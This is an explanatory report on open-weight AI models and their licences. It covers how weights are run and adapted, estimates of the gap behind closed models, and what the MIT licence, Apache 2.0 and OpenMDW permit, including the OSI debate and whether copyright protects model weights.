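# Open-weight AI models under MIT-style licences: what the licences permit and what they do not control

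## What is an open-weight model, and how close are such models to the best closed ones?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through a service. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's most capable models are closed. The best-known open-weight families, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, come from Chinese companies, but Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and, recently, Amazon have also published weights.

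Many of these files carry the MIT licence, a software licence of under 200 words from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It allows nearly any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 is longer and about as permissive. Other developers add conditions to the MIT text or write their own terms.

Researchers shared weights long before companies sold access to models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an essay from an industry analyst firm, traces the practice back to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI departed from this practice in 2019 by holding back GPT-2 for nine months, and closed models then became the commercial norm. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model strong enough to alarm investors, and a month later the chipmaker Nvidia briefly lost over half a trillion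 dollars of market value. By August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open-weight models held eight of the top ten places by volume of text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, so the ranking indicates popularity among developers rather than market share.

### Weights, and what people do with them

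A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies those lists by other numbers, called weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. Then it picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. No programmer chooses the individual weights, and a person cannot tell what the model will do by reading the file that contains them.

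To run a model, a user needs its weights, some deployment code (free programs exist) and enough memory to hold the weights. Memory is usually the hard part. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Quantisation reduces this by storing the weights at lower precision, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

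The largest models are harder to run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion weights running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits the weights would need about 1,630 gigabytes, so they fit only if stored at roughly 10 bits each or fewer. The model is fast enough to use because only 42 billion of the weights are used to produce each token. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and would fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits. RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally. Permission to run a model of that size is of little use without a rack of expensive hardware or a hosting company.

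Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It starts from the finished weights and changes them, so it needs far less data and computing than the original training did. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop it refusing dangerous requests. People also merge the weights of several models into one. Fine-tuned, merged and quantised models are all derivative models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Most American open models above 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face study summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

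In distillation, one model answers a very large number of questions and a developer trains a second model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the first model's weights, so closed models can be distilled too. Google makes its open Gemma models partly by distilling its own closed Gemini. Distilling a competitor's model can breach that competitor's terms of service.

API access means sending requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers, under that party's terms. It is the only way to use a closed model, but many people use open-weight models this way too. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, at least seven other companies were offering it as a service. Unlike customers of a closed model, customers of an open-weight model can choose among hosts or run the model themselves.

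### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, mostly disagrees with the common practice of calling these models "open source". Its separate definition for AI, published in October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Early drafts leaned towards requiring the data itself. The final text accepts detailed documentation where the developer cannot share the data, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains. Purists object that nobody can reproduce a model without its data, while pragmatists answer that developers have no right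 to share much of it.

The digital ministers of the G7 (2026), the group of seven large advanced economies, tried a sliding scale instead. Their non-binding framework, adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026, has four tiers, all of them free of charge:

- Open Source AI with Open Data: weights, deployment code, training code and the full training data, under an open source licence.
- Open Source AI: the same, except that detailed information may stand in for data that the developer cannot share for legal or technical reasons.
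- Open Weights AI: weights and deployment code only, under an open source licence.
- Weights Available AI: weights and deployment code under a licence with restrictions, whether commercial, geographical or on particular uses.

A model that arrives as weights and deployment code under the plain MIT licence belongs in the third tier. Add a revenue limit to the licence and it drops to the fourth. No licence, however generous, can lift it to the second, because that takes training code and information about the data. (In everyday speech "open-weight" covers both of the lower tiers, and the table further down uses it that way.)

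RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* interprets the framework as quietly retiring the term "open source AI". That seems a little strong, given that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) worked on the text with the G7 for three months and the second tier keeps the OSI's compromise on data. But RedMonk did back its practical point with data, sorting the 68 models then in its May 2026 survey by licence. Twenty-eight were closed, 20 were Open Weights AI, 20 were Weights Available AI, and none reached the top two tiers.

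That zero depends partly on which models RedMonk sampled. It chose them to compare benchmark scores, and left out OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and EleutherAI's Pythia. Both come with weights, code and data, but RedMonk did not think them competitive with the rest. RedMonk's survey, *Open and Closed* (2026), uses "open weight" for models with restrictive licences and "fully open" for those under MIT or Apache, which differs from the G7's usage. By September the firm was tracking 96 models, of which 51% were open in some fashion, down from 59% in the spring. The mix of models had also changed, so the drop is weak evidence of a retreat from openness.

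In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked what developers shipped in sixteen notable open releases, not only the licences, and found that none included the "data recipe" that the OSI asks for. The ten criteria printed next to this result come from the OSI's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data, so the finding makes sense only against the 2024 definition. Mozilla's introduction also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together. Fully open models therefore exist, but they are not the ones that most people download for their capability.

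### The leading models and their licences

| Model | Developer | Weights | Release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | about 120 billion | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | — | by May 2026 | MIT |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 561 billion | May–June 2026 | probably OpenMDW |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | — | June 2026 | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | July 2026 | own licence |
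| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8, largest version | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | by September 2026 | own licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | — | August–September 2026 | own licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | October 2026 | own licence |

Most of these licences appear in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build OLMo. He gives MIT for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2, Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and custom terms for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open. The split within Qwen3.8 comes from RedMonk. Nvidia's entry is inferred, because the company has been moving from its own wording to OpenMDW, a permissive licence that the Linux Foundation wrote for models. By September, OpenMDW governed 19 Nvidia models. Lambert dates GLM-5.3 to August, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models,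 gives 4 September. The discrepancy may arise only because Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model.

Permissive terms are still common across the whole field. Over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights had fairly permissive licences in mid-2026, according to Hugging Face figures in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*. But licences for the top models are getting tighter. Z.ai switched from MIT to its own licence from one version to the next, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 under tighter terms than its predecessor, with conditions that apply to large businesses. Alibaba gave its small model a standard licence and its big one a restrictive licence. Because terms vary this much within a model family, a user's permissions depend on the licence file that comes with the exact version.

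### How far behind the closed models?

Most estimates of the gap are in months. They usually measure how long after a closed model first reached a given test score an open-weight model matched it. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, or 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This average is more trustworthy than a comparison of any two models, because individual scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, scored 151.6 with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 with a range of 155 to 166.

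Mozilla's September figures use three measures. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader. On Epoch's index it was five points behind. The third measure uses data from METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Mozilla fitted a lag of 4.4 months to those data. Since the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, this lag means that closed models could manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. Mozilla calls this a simplified reproduction of METR's work. Its reference model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a task length of around 12 hours and dates from February 2026, so the figures in hours are well out of date even if the lag is not.

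*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), the autumn review Hugging Face published at the end of November, puts open-weight models two to five months behind the best closed ones. 凤凰网 attributes that range to a composite leaderboard called AI World.

The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

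Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind a fast-moving frontier for about two years. Epoch put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Mozilla claims in a headline that open models have "caught up" on capability and price, but these figures do not really support the claim about capability.

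The real gap may be somewhat larger. Developers often report their own benchmark results, and test questions can leak into training data, as RedMonk warns. All these methods also measure the gap from the day a closed model went on sale, though laboratories may have had equally strong models in private for some time before.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies a lot by task. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 ranked first for building web pages when it appeared and nearly tied the best closed model on work in a computer terminal (88.3 against 88.8). On expert professional work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which on the standard scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months.

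How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. RedMonk argues for comparing open-weight models with a fixed threshold, the level closed models reached in November 2025, when they became markedly more useful for programming. It estimates that open-weight models passed that level between April and August 2026. The gap also depends on the hardware available. In September, the best model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

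These estimates all use the strongest open-weight model available, whatever its licence. In May, RedMonk reported that restrictively licensed models had no advantage over those under MIT or Apache licences. Since then, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open have all come out under their developers' own terms, so a user who insists on a plain MIT licence is probably further behind the closed models than these estimates indicate.

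## What does the MIT licence allow people to do with a model?

The plain MIT licence lets people do almost anything with a model they download. They may run it, alter it, build a business on it and sell copies of it, provided that the copies include the copyright and permission notices. The wording comes from licences that MIT wrote for software, so some of it needs interpretation when applied to a file of numerical weights.

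### The text, clause by clause

The standard text, published by the Open Source Initiative as *The MIT License*, gives permission, free of charge, to "any person obtaining a copy" of the software and its documentation. Nobody has to sign or register anything. The permission comes directly from the copyright holder, so an engineer who gets the weights from a mirror site has the same permission as one who downloaded them from the developer. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, sums up the legal effect as a promise not to sue.

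The text defines "Software" only as the software and its documentation files. Weights aren't software in the everyday sense, so a very literal reader could argue that an MIT file in a model's repository covers only the code that sits beside the weights. For DeepSeek's early models that was actually the position. DeepSeek explained in an FAQ that its code was under MIT and its models under a separate custom licence. With its R1 model, in January 2025, the company announced that both code and models were under MIT. A developer that labels the weights themselves as MIT would have a hard time persuading a court that it meant only the code. The permission doesn't extend to anything the developer keeps back, such as training data that isn't in the download. (Whether weights attract copyright at all, and so whether anyone needs the permission, is a separate question.)

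The central words of the MIT licence are "to deal in the Software without restriction". Neither copyright law nor patent law gives "deal in" a fixed meaning, so a court would ask what the parties understood by it. According to the commentary, the phrase is open-ended enough to give a user a strong argument that the licence permits nearly any activity.

The licence then gives eight examples of what people may do: use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell copies. Using a model means running it, for any purpose and at any scale. Copying covers downloading the model, backing it up and loading the weights into memory on every server that runs it. Fine-tuning and quantisation are modifications. "Merge" has no relevant meaning in either statute, and a court would probably go by industry usage. Programmers use the word for combining code, and AI developers use it for blending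 the weights of several models. Publishing and distributing cover putting the model, changed or unchanged, on Hugging Face or on a customer's machine. Sublicensing means giving other people permissions of one's own.

According to the commentary, nobody can be sure whether the MIT licence includes a patent licence. The words "use" and "sell" are patent-law terms, but the text never mentions patents, and the copyright holder who grants the permission may not own any.

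The licence's one condition is that the copyright notice and the permission notice must appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The commentary reads this as applying when one person gives a copy to another. Recipients learn from the notice who made the work and that they have the same permission. They also receive the closing paragraph in capitals, in which the developer disclaims warranties and liability. Someone who ignores the condition loses the permission, at least in theory, and risks a copyright suit. The licence contains no revenue limit, list of forbidden uses or duty to publish improvements.

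### A worked example

Suppose a company that sells software to law firms downloads GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence. It fine-tunes the model on contracts, quantises the result and sells access to it online. A year later it ships the modified weights to its largest clients under a closed licence.

The company can download the model and run its first tests without paying or telling Z.ai anything. Read literally, the condition applies to "all copies", including internal ones, so it is simplest to leave the licence file in the folder it came in.

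Fine-tuning is a form of modification, which the licence explicitly allows. The company doesn't have to publish the new weights, describe what it changed or disclose the contracts. It also keeps whatever rights it has in its own contribution. The commentary explains, for code, that the MIT licence doesn't give the original author ownership of what other people add.

Quantisation is allowed too, but the phrase "substantial portions" is hard to apply to it. In source code, a substantial portion is a recognisable stretch of somebody's text. After fine-tuning and rounding, hardly any numbers in the file may match Z.ai's, although nearly everything the model can do comes from Z.ai's training. The licence contains no test for this. It makes sense to treat the file as a copy, since the notice is short and easy to include. An adapter, a small file of additional weights that works only when loaded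 alongside the original model, is a harder case. If the company had trained an adapter and distributed it alone, the file would arguably contain no portion of GLM-5.2, so the company would not need to include the notice.

Selling access is permitted, and Z.ai has no claim to a share of the revenue. It doesn't bring the notice condition into play either. The law firms send in documents and get text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Nobody receives a copy, so there is nothing for the notice to accompany, and the MIT licence doesn't oblige the company to tell customers which model they are using. (Other laws, or the company's own contracts, might.)

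Two details could complicate this. If the company gives the weights to an outside hosting firm, it has arguably distributed a copy, and the notice should go with it. If some of Z.ai's MIT-licensed code runs in the customer's browser, the customer does receive a copy of that code. According to the commentary, web developers routinely forget notices in this situation.

When the company ships the weights, it clearly has to include Z.ai's copyright notice and the MIT text. It may charge any price and add closed terms of its own, but it can't present Z.ai's material as its own property or as something it offers only under another licence.

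The same file can be offered under both closed terms and the MIT licence. Two lawyers discussed how this works in August 2026 on the mailing list where the OSI reviews new licences (Dolan, 2026, *For Approval*). Pamela Chestek, who practises open source law, pointed out that someone who sublicenses MIT material can pass on fewer rights than they received. Michael Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programmes, answered that a narrower sublicence can't take anything away from the original offer, because every recipient also has a direct grant from the first developer.

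So each law firm is bound by the closed terms for what the company added and has MIT permission for what came from Z.ai. With ordinary software, the firm could pick out the MIT files and use them freely. It can't do that here, because both contributions are mixed in the same numbers. It can still use its MIT rights by downloading the original GLM-5.2 and starting from there. But the fine-tuned file is closed for practical purposes, and a firm that passed it to a competitor would break its contract with the company.

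### Outputs and distillation

The MIT text doesn't mention what a program produces. The notice condition attaches to copies and substantial portions of the Software, and a model's answer to a question is normally neither. The company in the example can therefore sell, publish or keep its model's outputs without attaching anything to them. (If an output reproduces someone's text from the training data, that person's rights are another matter.)

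The same reading permits distillation, which means training a second model, usually called the student, on the first model's answers. Generating those answers counts as use, and no clause forbids training on them. The student contains none of the first model's weights, so its developer doesn't have to include the MIT notice and can choose any licence. But the licence doesn't mention distillation, so all of this is inferred, and a cautious developer might prefer explicit written permission.

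In its R1 release notice of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) invited users to "distill & commercialize freely". DeepSeek explained in its longer official statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that users could train other models on R1 by distillation because it was under the MIT licence.

DeepSeek also announced that customers could now use its API outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. The MIT licence couldn't have given them that permission, because customers who only call the API have no copy of the weights and so no rights under the licence. The terms of service govern how they may use the outputs.

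DeepSeek's move to the MIT licence changed less than its announcement suggested for people who already ran the weights themselves. The company's FAQ on its older custom licence already listed distillation, fine-tuning and proprietary products among the permitted uses. The move to MIT removed the older licence's use restrictions.

DeepSeek's V4 is also under the MIT licence, so anyone who runs it may distil from it as freely as from R1. The permission for API outputs is easier to withdraw, because a company can change its service terms for future customers. A developer collecting outputs through the API in December 2026 must follow the terms in force at that time, even if they differ from the January 2025 notice.

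R1's release also included six smaller "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by training existing open-weight models on R1's outputs. The notice describes all six as "fully open-sourced", but they aren't all under the MIT licence. Modular, an AI software company, lists them under Apache 2.0 or Meta's Llama 3 licence, depending on the base model. The 70-billion-weight version, for example, started as a Llama model, so Llama's terms apply to it, and TechTarget notes that those terms restrict commercial use above certain user numbers. R1's outputs added no licence conditions. Someone checking a distilled model's licence therefore has to find out which weights it started from, as well as which model's outputs it was trained on.

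### Can the developer take the permission back?

The MIT licence has no expiry date or termination clause, but it doesn't contain the word "irrevocable". How much that omission matters depends on whether public licences are contracts or one-way permissions with conditions attached, a debate the commentary calls theoretical. One party can't simply cancel a contract, but the traditional rule in common-law countries lets an owner withdraw a bare permission. Courts can still stop the owner from doing so after other people have reasonably relied on it.

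A company that spent heavily on fine-tuning because the weights were under the MIT licence would have a strong defence, stronger than that of someone who first obtained the weights after a well-publicised withdrawal.

Withdrawal would achieve little in practice, because the developer can take down its own download page but can't delete other people's copies. Each copy still includes an offer of permission to whoever obtains it. Dolan acknowledged the same limit for the Linux Foundation's own licence, writing that a revised text wouldn't reach existing users "since released models keep the license text they shipped with".

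A developer can, however, choose new terms for its next version, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The new licence covers only GLM-5.3, so the company in the example can go on using, modifying and selling its GLM-5.2 derivative indefinitely. It gets no rights in GLM-5.3 unless it accepts Z.ai's terms. If it stays with GLM-5.2, its model will quickly fall behind newer ones, which are released every few months.

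Looser terms don't automatically apply to earlier models either. In May 2026 Nvidia announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four model families. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a blog post on the licence's website, points out that this didn't change the licence of earlier models in those families.

### What Apache 2.0 adds

Apache 2.0 permits the same activities but specifies several things that MIT leaves vague. It describes its copyright licence as perpetual and irrevocable. Each contributor also expressly licenses to users any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. For a model, such patents might cover a way of arranging the layers or speeding up the computation. Neither Apache nor MIT protects users from third-party patents.

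A user who sues anyone, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that work but keeps the copyright licence. Lawyers call this defensive termination, because it discourages people from using the work while suing over it.

If the company in the example had started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is under Apache 2.0, nothing would change until it shipped the weights. Apache would then require slightly more than MIT. The company would have to put a prominent notice in any files it had modified, saying that it had changed them. If the original came with a NOTICE file, the company would also have to include the relevant attributions from it. Apache is clearer than MIT about closed terms. It expressly lets people put their own terms on their modifications, or on a derivative work as a whole, provided they also meet the Apache conditions.

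Apache also grants no trademark rights. The company could truthfully describe its product as based on gpt-oss, but it couldn't market the product under OpenAI's name. MIT has no trademark clause, so it doesn't grant permission to use brand names either, and ordinary trademark law still applies.

Richard Fontana, a commercial lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that applying permissive software licences to models is "fairly straightforward". Fontana recommends Apache 2.0 for weights mainly because many people already understand it.

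### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open source projects, thinks models need their own licence. *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) gave the foundation's reasons when the first version of OpenMDW appeared. A model release contains weights, code, data and documents, and different legal rights may protect each of them. A software licence covers some of these clearly and others only by interpretation. Academic researchers had told the foundation that they struggled to work out which licence text applied to which part.

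OpenMDW is a short licence that borrows MIT's phrase about dealing in the material without restriction. It covers the model and whatever else the developer releases under it, and it grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights. Database rights, which exist mainly in Europe, protect the investment in compiling a collection of data. The licence also states that it places no restrictions on outputs, so users don't have to infer a right to distil from the absence of a prohibition.

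| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | yes | yes | yes |
| Patent licence | unclear | yes | yes |
| Database and trade-secret rights | not mentioned | not mentioned | yes |
| Effect of suing over the licensed material | none stated | a patent suit ends the patent licence | a patent or copyright suit ends all rights |
| Owed when passing on copies | copyright notice, licence text | licence text, notices, statement of changes, any NOTICE file | licence text, notices of copyright and origin |
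| Trademarks | not mentioned | excluded | not among the rights granted |
| Outputs | not mentioned | not mentioned | unrestricted |

The lawsuit clause has caused most of the problems. Version 1.0 ended a user's rights only if they sued over patents. Version 1.1, released on 28 May 2026, added copyright lawsuits. A user who starts or willingly joins a lawsuit claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright now loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first.

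The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 for the OSI's approval on 13 August, and Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, objected the same day. Under one clause, a programmer who sues because they believe the developer infringed their copyright by training a model on their code loses their rights to the model and to any Python code distributed with it. Many open source programmers already feel that AI companies have misappropriated their work, so the clause affects the people whose code developers used to train the models. Fontana knew of no approved open source licence that would treat them this way.

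Fontana also found the clause's scope unclear. "Model Materials" can include more than one model, and the text doesn't require the developer to publish them in one place. A copyright claim over a model on Hugging Face could conceivably end someone's rights to the documentation of a different model on another site.

Dolan defended the clause on grounds of symmetry, arguing that nobody should be able to exploit a licence while claiming in court that the licensed material is unlawful. His historical example was SCO, which claimed rights in the Linux kernel while continuing to distribute it and sell licences to it. A clause limited to patents would miss the main risk for a model's publisher, which is a lawsuit over copyright in the training material, whereas patent suits were the realistic threat to software publishers when Apache 2.0 came out in 2004. The programmer in Fontana's example can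 still sue and win damages or an injunction. A suit over a particular output doesn't trigger the clause, as long as it doesn't claim that the model itself infringes.

Dolan also made a commercial argument, that developers who can't get this protection in a standard licence will probably write their own and add other restrictions. Nvidia's previous licence, which inspired the change in OpenMDW, already ended if a user brought a copyright suit. The Llama licences go further, since a claim about outputs can end them, and they also restrict how the models are used.

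Chestek thought the comparison with patents failed. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, but copyright infringement requires someone to copy the work. The clause therefore shields a developer from some of the consequences of its own copying. Chestek gave the example of a programmer whose MIT-licensed code ends up in an OpenMDW release without the required notice. Dolan confirmed that the clause would apply if this programmer sued for infringement.

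The programmer can still go to court, as Dolan said, so Chestek's claim that they "cannot bring a claim" is too strong. Dolan's other argument, that a wronged developer loses nothing they want because plenty of other models are available, is less convincing for a firm that has spent a year building products on one model. Such a firm might decide that a justified claim wasn't worth the disruption. The plain MIT licence doesn't force that choice, because a programmer can sue Z.ai over the training of GLM-5.2 and keep using the model in the meantime.

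The two sides also disagreed about precedent. Fontana first thought that such clauses in modern licences ended only patent rights, but then accepted that he had misread the Mozilla Public License 2.0, under which a patent suit also ends the copyright licence. Ending all of a user's rights therefore isn't new. Dolan initially suspected that only OpenMDW let a copyright claim trigger termination, but ten days later he cited OCLC-2.0, an older approved licence that ends on any intellectual property claim. Fontana replied that earlier approvals don't bind the OSI. Its rules also allow it to reject a licence that fails to ensure software freedom, even if reviewers can't identify a specific criterion it breaks. Another participant, Josh Berkus, thought the list would have approved the clause with little argument ten years earlier. Fontana, who was on the OSI's board at that time, thought it would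 have met a hostile reception.

Chestek also objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material. Users cannot clear training data they have never seen. Chestek feared that a developer facing a lawsuit might treat a user's failure to clear these rights as a breach and declare the user's licence terminated. Dolan answered that the paragraph only allocates risk, and that Apache 2.0 contains a similar sentence. He conceded that the criticism of the drafting was probably fair, and offered to explain the intended meaning in an FAQ. A change to the text would be more reassuring, because it would bind whoever used the licence. Chestek was willing to support version 1.0 if the foundation fixed this paragraph, but opposed version 1.1 because of the copyright trigger.

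The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had encouraged the submission, according to its September 2026 newsletter, *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier*. The OSI's executive director, Duane O'Brien, wrote there that working out whether software licences suit models would be "messy".

Developers have started using OpenMDW without waiting for the OSI. By the end of August, cross had counted 48 separate releases under the licence from 12 publishers, leaving out copies and quantised versions by third parties. Nvidia published 30 of the 48, and the Linux Foundation lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models using version 1.1. Two smaller AI companies, Arcee AI and Poolside, have also adopted version 1.1, while ByteDance released its Seed-X translation models under version 1.0.

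Fontana told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0 and knew of no plans at Red Hat to use it. Most developers of the strongest open-weight models use other terms. Meta helped develop OpenMDW but released Muse Spark Open in October under its own licence.

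## Does the licence bind anyone if weights are not protected by copyright?

Someone who owns the copyright in a file can stop other people from copying or adapting it. The MIT licence permits them to do both on condition that they pass on the notices. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, the developer has no copyright power to stop anyone from copying them, and the notice condition has no legal force unless some other right or an agreement supports it.

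No court in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found "no settled precedent" and thought protection unlikely. Lawyers therefore argue by analogy with related cases about software, databases and machine-generated images.

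### Conditions and promises

The leading American case on open source licences, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned free software for controlling model trains, published by a volunteer project that Robert Jacobsen ran. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices, which the licence required. The trial court treated this as a breach of contract at most, because the licence had allowed the copying itself. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the copier kept the attribution, which made attribution a condition of the permission. Copying the files without meeting that condition was therefore copyright infringement.

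A licence can also contain promises, which lawyers call covenants, such as a promise to send improvements back to the developer. Breaking one leads only to a contract claim. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a copyright suit can enforce only limits tied directly to the copyright grant.

A licensor can bring a copyright infringement claim against anyone who copies the file, even someone who never agreed to the licence, and a court can order that person to stop. A contract claim works only against someone who did agree, and it usually yields compensation for a loss, which is hard to calculate when the file was free.

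The MIT text grants permission "subject to the following conditions", so the duty to pass on the notices looks like the condition in *Jacobsen*. Nobody has to sign the licence, because someone who copies an MIT-licensed program either relies on the licence and must meet its condition, or has no permission and infringes. Chae and colleagues therefore describe open source licences as one-way grants that don't need the user's assent. But if copyright doesn't cover the file, the user can argue that they never needed permission.

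### The case against copyright in weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, base their argument mainly on authorship. American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist, because the user asks for a poem or a picture but the machine determines the form it takes.

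Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar. The developer picks the data, the architecture and the training method, and then an automated procedure sets the weights.

They also argue that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act excludes any procedure, process or method of operation from protection, whatever form it takes, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. This objection would apply even if a court accepted that the developer was the author.

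EU law contains a similar obstacle to copyright in weights. The Court of Justice has held that a component is not original where its technical function dictates its expression. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* notes that a weight can be expressed only as its numerical value, and considers this harder to overcome than the lack of a human author.

Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation reached the same conclusion, telling TechTarget that a weights file looks like "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it" and contains no copyrightable works. The foundation's OpenMDW licence covers more than copyright, so it doesn't depend on weights being copyrightable.

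### The case for copyright in weights

Compiled software also looks like meaningless data, which is an obvious objection to Dolan's argument. A compiler turns a programmer's text into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine runs, and American courts have protected object code since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, derives from text that a human wrote. That seems right, but it makes the dispute about how much of the result comes from people, so Dolan's point about the file's appearance settles very little.

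People contribute a lot to a model's weights. They filter the data, write example answers, decide which behaviour to reward and throw away runs that went badly. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) leaves open whether such choices make the trainers authors of the weights. The Copyright Office is open to some claims of authorship through selection. It registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image composed entirely of AI-generated parts, after the applicant showed how much control had gone into placing each part.

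A developer would struggle to show that kind of control. The person who made the image could explain why each piece was there. A developer who adds a thousand legal contracts to the training data will change many weights, but can't say beforehand which ones or by how much.

Developers could instead claim copyright in the training data as a collection. US law protects a collection only if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a mass of scraped web pages, cleaned by automatic filters, would qualify. A small set of examples that experts chose by hand might, but copyright in the examples wouldn't automatically extend to a model trained on them. A developer could also argue that the model has memorised texts that the developer owns. That would be an awkward argument for a company that is telling another court that its models don't store other people's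 books. (Courts in London and Munich have already taken different approaches to whether a model contains copies of its training works, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).)

The code that loads and runs the weights is the part of a release most likely to be protected by copyright. It is also the easiest part to replace, since many free programs can run the same weights.

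### What courts have decided about neural networks

Developers have a stronger argument for copyright in weights in the UK. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that a neural network is a computer program because it is in essence "a set of instructions to manipulate data", as quoted in Mondaq's *A farewell to Aerotel and a welcome to the intermediate step*. The Court of Appeal had earlier held that the weights and biases themselves are a program, according to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*.

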